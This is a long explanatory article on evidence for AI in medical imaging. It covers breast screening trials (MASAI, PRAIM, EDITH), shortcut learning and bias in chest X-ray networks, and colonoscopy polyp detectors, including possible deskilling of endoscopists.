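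By the same calculation, screening found 270 invasive cancers with AI and 217 without it, so most of the additional cancers were invasive. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, argues that these additional cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since treatment works best on such tumours. However, slow-growing tumours are also likely to be small and confined to the breast when screening finds them.

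The next screening round will provide better evidence. If the AI procedure mainly found cancers early, that round should find fewer in the AI group than in the control group. If the numbers are about equal, many of the additional cancers were probably overdiagnosed. Lång told Allegretto that her team plans to study that round and is reviewing the interval cancers to determine which were visible in hindsight.

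MASAI did not measure whether AI prevents deaths, although Live Science's *A second set of eyes* called it the first proof that AI improves outcomes for breast cancer patients. Such an effect would be extremely hard to measure. British screening covers about 2.1 million women a year and prevents about 1,300 deaths, according to University of Cambridge figures quoted by Xinhua (2026). At that rate, screening a group the size of one of MASAI's two groups would prevent about 33 deaths. If AI made screening 10% more effective, the difference would be about three deaths, spread over many years.

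### One country and one product

The researchers acknowledge several limits. They ran the trial in a single country, with one AI program and one type of mammography machine, and did not record the women's ethnicity. The radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced. Lång recommends that hospitals introduce AI cautiously, use only tested products and keep monitoring the results, because the effects may differ between screening programmes and change over time. Jessie Gommers, the first author, added that the results do not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every mammogram.

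A new version of the same program can also behave differently. The Norwegian researchers who described MASAI's reading rules compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with the newer 2.1. The share of cancers that received the highest score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% for screen-detected cancers and stayed at about 45% for interval cancers. The newer version was better at recognising cancers that radiologists already find, but not those they miss. A hospital that installs it therefore has little reason to expect fewer interval cancers than MASAI had.

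Programs may also need a different threshold at each hospital. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a 2026 test on stored images of 50,000 British women. The developer first used 10,000 cases from each of two screening centres to choose that centre's threshold, and said it would do the same before any real installation.

### The PRAIM study in Germany

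In PRAIM, a larger observational study in Germany, radiologists used a different program in routine screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the results of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites. The study involved 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the Berlin company that makes the program.

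Vara uses convolutional networks to tag the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's list. It also uses them as a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads these images without help, and the program raises an alert only if the radiologist judges them normal. Because the alert comes after the first judgement, automation bias is less likely.

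In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all the cancers found in that group. Among the examinations that the program had tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers. The outcome of the 1,156 rejected alerts is unknown, so some may have pointed to cancers that the radiologists missed.

Eisemann and colleagues wanted to observe an approved product in everyday use, so they did not randomise and let each radiologist choose whether to use it. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the program. Letting radiologists choose caused a serious problem, because the control group received too many suspicious cases. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags before they chose, and some used Vara's software for the tagged examinations, then switched to their usual software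 for the rest. They did so partly because Vara's software at first could not enlarge all four images together.

The researchers had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given its readers and its tag, and gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have gone either way. The correction had a large effect:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
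|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the advantage in cancers found and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. It was necessary, and several alternative methods gave similar results. To check for remaining bias, the researchers looked for an effect where there should have been none. They found a difference of only 0.8%, but its 95% interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the reported 17.6% increase in detection could still be several points too high or too low. MASAI didn't need such a correction because it assigned women to groups at random.

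The two studies can be compared by the type of cancer found. The figures for MASAI come from the counts above, and those for PRAIM are the corrected ones:

| Cancers found per 1,000 women | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 5.1 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| In situ | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The in-situ figures are very similar, although the countries, programs and reading procedures differed. More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Concern about overdiagnosis is therefore stronger for PRAIM than for MASAI. Eisemann and colleagues raise this concern, and they expected to need two to three years of follow-up to learn about interval cancers. They still called for urgent efforts to put AI into screening guidelines, which is hard to justify before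 those results are available.

They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher. But the calculation counts only cancers that the radiologists found, so it omits any that the program and both radiologists missed.

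### Decisions in Sweden and the United Kingdom

Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in breast screening, and Lång expects more to follow, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. MASAI provides stronger support for adopting AI than any evidence did for CAD in the 1990s, particularly in regions that use the same program and reading rules as the trial.

The United Kingdom's own trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and is due to include about 660,000 women at some 30 screening centres. Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of its two leaders, co-wrote the critical review of 2021. Xinhua reports that the National Health Service will change its procedure only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current one.

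ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public register, sets out the design. Chance decides which procedure a centre uses on each clinic day:

- Two people read every mammogram, as they do now.
- One person reads the mammogram, and AI replaces the second reader.
- AI sorts the mammograms first. One person reads those with a low score and two read those with a high score, and a very high score always leads to a further review.

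EDITH will test several products and will also randomise which one each centre receives. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will run the products on the same stored mammograms to compare them directly. They will keep women in the main analysis even if the software can't read their images, for instance because of breast implants. Many studies of eye screening excluded patients whose images the software couldn't read.

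In EDITH, each AI procedure must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading to count as a meaningful improvement, and it may cause at most two more recalls per 1,000. With about 220,000 women in each group, these limits amount to 220 more cancers and 440 more recalls. The first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, so a higher detection rate could again reflect overdiagnosis. The final analysis requires a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up. If the last women join in November 2028 as planned, it can't be complete before late 2031. By then EDITH should have several times as many interval cancers as MASAI and could show whether AI reduces them.

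The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes EDITH but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Choosing women for an MRI scan

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI after a negative mammogram to estimate each woman's risk from the images. The researchers compared women at high risk who had an additional MRI scan with similar women who did not. The comparison included 1,315 women. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the results, which the researchers published on 30 November 2026. Over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group had an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, or cancer in the lymph nodes, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI.

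The difference is large, but it rests on few cases, roughly three women compared with 17 if the groups were about equal in size. It shows that MRI helped women the program had selected, but not that the program selects better than other methods, because every woman in the comparison had a high AI score. The researchers point to an earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, which offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts and prevented fewer interval cancers per 1,000, but the two trials took place in different countries and years. A fairer test would assign women at random to selection by AI or by breast density, with the same number of MRI scans for each method.

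## Chest X-rays and networks that relied on the wrong cues

Chest X-rays vary much more than screening mammograms, which show mostly healthy women in standard positions. Some patients stand at a fixed X-ray machine, while others are too ill to leave their beds and need a portable one. The machine, the patient's position and the markers on the picture may therefore differ between sicker and healthier people. A network can use these differences as a shortcut, as it can with differences between scanners in tissue images or lamps in a factory, and score well without recognising the disease.

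### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396 and a hospital network in Indiana 3,807. The researchers trained one standard convolutional design on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept the Indiana images for external validation. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

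| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both together | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on X-rays from one hospital did worse on those from the other. The networks also did worse on the Indiana X-rays, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so chance could explain the Indiana differences.

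In the bottom row, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. Within each hospital it was no better than a network trained there, so it had not become better at recognising pneumonia. It had an advantage only on the pooled test, where 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were labelled "pneumonia" and only 1.2% of NIH's were.

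The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital each image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

### How recognising the hospital raises the score

Suppose hospital A has 100 X-rays, 40 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B has 250, 10 of them with pneumonia. A program ignores the lungs and gives every image from A a score of 0.40 and every image from B a score of 0.04. For the AUC, a tie between an ill patient and a healthy one counts as half:

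| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 40 × 240 = 9,600 | 9,600 |
| B | A | 10 × 60 = 600 | 0 |
| A | A | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 1,200 |
| B | B | 10 × 240 = 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Total | | 15,000 | 12,000 |

The AUC is 12,000 / 15,000 = 0.80, although the program detects no signs of pneumonia. At a third hospital, it gives every image the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC falls to 0.5. When Zech and colleagues did the same calculation with their real test images, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, higher than any of their networks achieved within a single hospital.

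They then varied the strength of the shortcut by changing how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each new training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

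A clinic would notice the difference as more false alarms. At a threshold that caught about 95% of the pneumonia cases, the network trained on both hospitals had a specificity of 70.6% on the pooled images but 23.0% in Indiana. There it flagged 38 of the 39 cases, along with about 2,900 people without pneumonia. The researchers had reset the threshold for each test, so a poorly placed threshold doesn't explain the drop.

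Part of the gap in disease rates came from the labels. The software that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, while the labels at the other two sites were stricter. But a network can exploit a gap caused by labelling as easily as one caused by illness.

A network can rely on the wrong cues even when it is trained and tested at one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network identified whether portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The researchers noticed the reversed images only when they went through the pictures by hand.

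### The cues behind the COVID-19 networks

In 2020 many researchers built networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Few images of the new disease existed, so researchers often took all the positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another. A network could then score well just by telling the collections apart.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays to see what they had learned. The first training set combined 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with negative images from the NIH. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Performance also dropped sharply when networks were trained on the Spanish images and tested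 on the first set. This surprised the researchers because the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region. However, the negative images came from a single hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period.

The team ruled out some other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better, and the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

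To find the cues, they used heat maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the result. Zech and colleagues had used a simple kind. Their network's last convolutional layer divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 regions, and the score of the region in row i and column j for a given class is

Y(i, j) = B(0) + Σ B(k) · X(k, i, j)

Here X(k, i, j) is the value of map k in that region, and B(k) is the weight the final layer gives to that map for the class. With "NIH" as the class, on average about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Image corners were especially influential, as were the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients to mark left or right.

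DeGrave and colleagues used a finer method, which estimates how the output responds to each pixel. Some of their maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists normally use to look for COVID-19.

A heat map shows which pixels influenced the network, but not which property of those pixels mattered. If it highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to disease or to the sharpness of the picture. A cue that covers the whole image, such as contrast, produces no suspicious spot on the map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found such cues, in sharpness and contrast, in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A sensible-looking map is therefore weak evidence that a network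 is sound, although a map that highlights a marker does give researchers something to test.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 (the probability of the disease divided by the probability of its absence) by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. These figures come from one pair of images, so their exact size means little, but a marker should have no effect on a diagnosis.

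The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative images resemble positive ones and vice versa. It changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders, and the diagnostic network reliably gave the edited images the opposite result. Anyone able to alter images could exploit this weakness, and the changes might not be obvious to a doctor. Hospitals therefore have to protect the images on their way from the X-ray machine to the software.

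### Why no published COVID-19 model was ready for patients

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed the whole field. They searched for papers from January to early October 2020 on models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays or CT scans:

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
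| Search results | 2,212 |
| Duplicates removed | 2,150 |
| Title or abstract relevant | 415 |
| Full text eligible | 319 |
| Passed the quality check | 61 |

According to the University of Cambridge, the figure in the last row is 62 in the 2021 journal version. The quality check concerned documentation. Of the 215 deep-learning papers that failed, 61% lacked an adequate explanation of how the researchers chose the final model, and 58% lacked an explanation of how they prepared the images. A failed check means that nobody else could reproduce the work from the paper. It does not prove that the model was bad, since some good papers from leading journals also failed.

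Of the 61 remaining papers, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the risk in the other seven was unclear. Only 12 tested their models on external images. One more claimed to do so, but its test collection contained the images used for training. Such overlaps were easy to miss because people merged public collections and republished them under new names.

Sixteen papers took their comparison images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five with pneumonia, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A network could do well on these images by distinguishing children from adults. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment that removed the lungs from the images. A network could still recognise the source collections with an AUC of at least 0.92 and "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

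The reported accuracies of the X-ray models ranged from 88% to 99%. Roberts and colleagues still concluded that none of the models was fit for clinical use, because no paper combined a reproducible description, sound methods and enough external validation.

These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research.

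### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

A shortcut can also exist within a single diagnosis. In pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. The AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the cases in the test had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The network performed worse on untreated patients,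 for whom a warning would have been most valuable because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

External validation could easily miss this fault. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so the shortcut works at a new hospital too.

Instead of going through the errors to find such subgroups, one can define them in advance and label the test images accordingly. The researchers did this for a hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 and found that its sensitivity was 98.1% overall but only 90.0% for subtle fractures, of which the test had only 38. They also tried an automatic method, which groups images that produce similar values inside the network and compares the groups' error rates. For collapsed lung, 84% of the images in the group with few errors had a drain, compared with 17% in the group with many. The method worked poorly on a collection of bone X-rays, and a person still has to work out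 what the images in a group with many errors have in common.

### Unequal miss rates between groups of patients

Good average performance can also hide differences between women and men or between ethnic groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three US collections totaling 707,626 X-rays. They measured how often the networks reported "no finding" for patients who were ill. In the largest collection, from Boston, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The rates were often even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups.

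The NIH images gave a different result, with more misses among men and people over 80. The test included few patients over 80, and the images may not represent patients at ordinary hospitals because NIH admits only people with illnesses it is studying.

In most of the data, groups with more misses had fewer false alarms, so the networks were more likely to label these patients healthy whether or not they were ill. Poor image quality or random error would have raised both rates. One likely reason, at least for young patients, is that fewer of them are ill. A network that can estimate age from an X-ray will give young patients lower scores, so a single threshold for everyone will miss more of the young people who are ill.

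The choice of measure can reverse the comparison between groups. Suppose a network examines 100 young patients, 20 of them ill, and 100 older patients, 60 of them ill. It gives a "no finding" result to 6 of the ill and 72 of the healthy young patients, and to 12 of the ill and 32 of the healthy older patients. The miss rate is higher for the young (30% compared with 20%), but only 8% of their "no finding" results are wrong, compared with 27% for the older patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal in their data. They give priority to the miss rate, which makes sense if the software decides who has to wait for a doctor.

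Separate thresholds could equalise the miss rates, but the software would need data on each patient's group, and groups defined by combinations of age, sex and ethnicity soon become too small for a reliable threshold. The labels are also a problem, because software took them from the reports of doctors, who underdiagnose some of the same groups. If a doctor and the network both missed an illness, the study counted no error.

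The mix of diseases can also produce gaps between groups. A group with more hard-to-see illnesses will have more misses even if the network detects each illness equally well in every group. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by testing every group on the same combination of findings and labels, and future comparisons should do the same.

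### Larger pretrained models

Newer models learn from X-rays together with the radiologists' reports, so nobody has to label each image. Even with more data and a different kind of training, they can still rely on the wrong cues. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), all but one of the models detected collapsed lungs better on X-rays with drains than on those without.

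Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied MedCLIP, whose image-processing part is a convolutional network. Its AUC for collapsed lung was 0.840 in patients with drains and 0.812 in those without, a much smaller gap than in 2019. The small gap may not mean that the model ignores drains, because the researchers appear to have compared ill patients with drains only with other patients who had drains, and a drain can't help distinguish between patients who all have one. The labels were also poor. Three of five images that the researchers checked by eye showed a drain despite being labelled as having none, and another public collection contained a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

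Differences between patient groups also persist. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared the model CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays. CheXzero matched or beat the radiologists on several findings, but its miss rates differed more between groups than theirs did. The published p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, greatly overstate how certain a test with 666 images can be. But larger collections also showed gaps, including a Spanish one in which the model's miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

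The model's internal values also predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.92 and whether the patient was Black with an AUC of 0.78, while the radiologists did barely better than chance at identifying a patient's race. The model could therefore have used demographics as a shortcut, but these results do not prove that it did.

Ordinary convolutional networks also work better for some groups of patients than for others. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network did better for men than for women in all three X-ray collections tested, and best for people aged 40 to 64, the age group with the most images.

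### Remedies and local checks

External validation exposed the problem in Indiana and Spain, but it can miss other shortcuts besides chest drains. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in both of their sets. Some of the networks' performance on the external test may therefore also have come from shortcuts, and the researchers concluded that only a minority of the total performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

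Balanced training data addresses the cause of the problem. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital supply both positive and negative images. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, the network trained on data with equal disease rates had the lowest internal score and the highest score in Indiana. The gain is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 cases, but the internal score did not overstate the network's performance. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that simply collecting more images does not necessarily help.

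Developers can also train a network to disregard a known cue, as one team did with scanners in the mitosis contests. This requires labels for the cue, and it fails when the cue matches the disease perfectly, as it did in many COVID-19 collections. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) sets up a fair test of such methods. In the training set, 75% of the images with a collapsed lung show a drain, and 75% of the other images do not. The test set has equal numbers of all four combinations of collapsed lung and drain. A network that only detected drains would score an AUC of 0.75 on images like those in training but 0.5 on the test set.

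Developers cannot list in advance every cue a network might use. *RoentMod* (2025) introduces software that adds signs of a disease to a real X-ray, so researchers can see whether a network's scores for other diseases change when they should not. Its results suggest that leading networks may still use one disease as a clue to another.

Hospitals that buy a finished product usually can't retrain it, but they can test it on their own patients. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a study from July 2026, tested one such product at several centres in two countries, using CT scans as the reference standard. The product was best at conspicuous findings, such as collapsed lungs and fractures, and weaker on subtle ones. Its performance also varied between centres. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental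 Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) found that commercial systems for detecting blood clots in the lungs on CT scans performed differently in routine use than in the tests for their US clearance. They did worse on smaller clots. Their results were broadly similar across patient groups, but the study included too few patients from some ethnic minorities to be sure.

A local test sometimes leads to a simple correction. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested an adult product on children and improved the product's results by choosing new thresholds, especially for the youngest. Hospitals also have to repeat the test. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that a COVID-19 network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, covering a longer period of the pandemic.

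A hospital testing the software has to count the dangerous cases separately. To rule out a miss rate above 10% for untreated collapsed lungs, it needs at least 29 such cases, not counting patients who already have a drain, and the software has to flag every one. The arithmetic is the same as for cracks in welds.

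## Colonoscopy and the skills of doctors who work with a detector

Researchers can test chest X-ray software on stored images, because the picture is finished before anyone interprets it. In a colonoscopy, the doctor produces the images while steering a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel. The network can only detect growths that the camera shows, so the result depends on the doctor's technique as well as the network, and working with the network may change that technique.

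### Boxes on live video

Most bowel cancers develop from polyps, small growths on the bowel wall. The main precancerous type is the adenoma. Sessile serrated lesions can also turn into cancer and are harder to see. Doctors can remove polyps during a colonoscopy, so the examination prevents cancers as well as finding them.

The doctor pushes the tube to the far end of the bowel and inspects the wall while withdrawing the tube, which takes about ten minutes. Meanwhile, the detector processes the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. *Computer-aided detection may improve detection of polyps and adenomas* (Wong and Su, 2024) describes such detectors as convolutional networks. The doctor decides whether the box marks a real polyp and whether to remove it. In ASGBI's *The AI in the room*, a surgeon admits to feeling briefly irritated when a detector first flagged a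 flat lesion that the surgeon had just passed over.

### The adenoma detection rate as a stand-in for prevention

A detector is meant to prevent cancer, but cancers after a colonoscopy are rare and take years to appear. Researchers therefore measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop cancer before their next examination. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Versus Standard Colonoscopy*, the risk of a fatal cancer in that interval is about 5% lower for each additional percentage point in a doctor's rate. Guidelines set a target rate of at least 35% for people at average risk.

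The relation comes from comparing doctors, so it may not hold for detectors. A doctor with a high rate probably inspects the whole bowel more carefully and finds more polyps of every size. A detector could raise the rate just by finding more tiny adenomas, since a patient with one tiny adenoma counts as much as a patient with three large ones. If the relation did hold for detectors, a rise of eight points would multiply the risk of a fatal interval cancer by 0.95⁸, or 0.66, preventing about a third of these deaths.

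### More adenomas, mostly small ones

An early Italian trial raised hopes when it found an adenoma detection rate of 54% with a detector and 40% without. HealthDay's *Computer-Aided Detection Colonoscopies Tied to Improved Adenoma Detection Rate* (2024) summarises a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with 36,201 cases, in which the rate was 44.7% with a detector and 36.7% without.

In some trials, each patient had two colonoscopies in a row, so researchers could count the adenomas that the first missed. The miss rate was 16.1% with a detector and 35.3% without, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review. This is good evidence that doctors overlook many visible polyps and that a detector helps them notice some of these.

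Most of the additional polyps found with a detector are small. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (Xu, 2026) pooled 13 trials that counted polyps by size. The average number of polyps found per patient rose by 0.21 standard deviations for polyps of up to 5 millimetres, by 0.02 for those of 6 to 9 millimetres and by 0.01 for larger ones. The increase for the smallest polyps varied greatly between trials. In the analysis of 44 trials, the share of patients with an advanced growth, the kind most likely to become cancer, was 12.7% with a detector and 11.5% without.

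Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight products separately in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*. They found a higher adenoma detection rate with each, although chance could explain the result for two. None of the trials was blinded, so the doctors knew when the detector was on, and doctors who know that researchers are watching may search differently. The review found no data on later cancers or deaths.

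### Trials that found no gain

Several trials closer to ordinary practice found little or no benefit. In a Spanish trial of 3,213 people with positive stool tests, doctors found advanced growths in 34.8% of patients when they used a detector and 34.6% when they did not, according to HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate*. The adenoma detection rate did not differ either. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, a randomised trial from 2024, also found no significant gain in adenoma detection. Experienced doctors had a detection rate of 43% without the detector and 44% with it. They found sessile serrated lesions in more patients with the detector (27% compared with 11%), but this was one of many comparisons in the trial.

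The benefit sometimes persists in routine practice, where the British trial COLO-DETECT found more adenomas with a detector. Results for people at high risk also conflict. Focus Taiwan's *AI helps colonoscopies detect more lesions in high-risk patients* (2026) reports a gain in one trial, while Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Lynch-Syndrom* (2026) reports none in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer.

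One likely reason for the differences is that a doctor who already notices nearly every visible polyp has little to gain from a detector. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, found a benefit for trainees and other less experienced doctors.

### Three panels and the same evidence

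In March 2025 three panels published guidelines that drew on the same trials and the same computer model. The model followed 100,000 imaginary people in their sixties for ten years after screening. Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, give the results per 10,000 people:

| Over ten years | Without detector | With detector | 95% interval for the difference |
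|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 35 fewer to 17 more |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 10 fewer to 18 more |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 582 to 688 more |

For every cancer prevented, about 58 more people would need follow-up. The extra follow-up is fairly certain, but the prevented cancers are not, because the model's link between detection rates and cancer comes from observational data. The estimate assumes that removing the additional adenomas found with a detector prevents cancer as effectively as removing those found by a more careful doctor, which could not be tested with the model.

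The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weakly recommended detectors for screening and follow-up, by 13 votes to 6. Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) weakly recommended against routine use in their *BMJ* guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation either way.

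The editorial *Same evidence but different recommendations* (2025) attributes the split partly to who sat on the panels. The European panel consisted only of clinicians, while the *BMJ* panel included three patients and seven specialists in research methods. The *BMJ* panel gave more weight to the burden of repeated colonoscopies and anxiety. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a weak recommendation lets patients choose either way.

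In March 2026 NICE, which advises the health service in England, published *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps*. The guidance allows hospitals to use six detectors for four years while the companies collect evidence, including the number of cancers after colonoscopy. This is sensible because another trial that counts only adenomas would not settle the disagreement.

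### Unaided detection in Poland

The guideline panels compared colonoscopy with and without a detector, but did not consider whether doctors who use one become worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined this at four Polish centres that introduced the same detector in November and December 2021. The detector then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, under the rules of a larger trial.

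The study covered 19 doctors, 16 physicians and three surgeons, with an average of nearly 28 years of experience. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared the roughly three months before the detector arrived with the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the new arrangement. The results were:

| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
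|---|---|---|---|
| Before the detector arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, detector off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, detector on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the detector and searched less attentively without it. If so, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of detectors. In the later months alone, the detector seems to raise the rate from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the same doctors had reached 28.4% before they started using it.

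Both later rates in the last row could also be lower because the later patients had fewer adenomas, even if no doctor had lost any skill. The later patients were somewhat younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. More of the later patients were men, which should have raised the rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for age under or over 60. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so the adjustment may have missed other differences.

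Workload is another possible cause. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. The doctors' total workload may have grown much less, since they no longer did screening examinations. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

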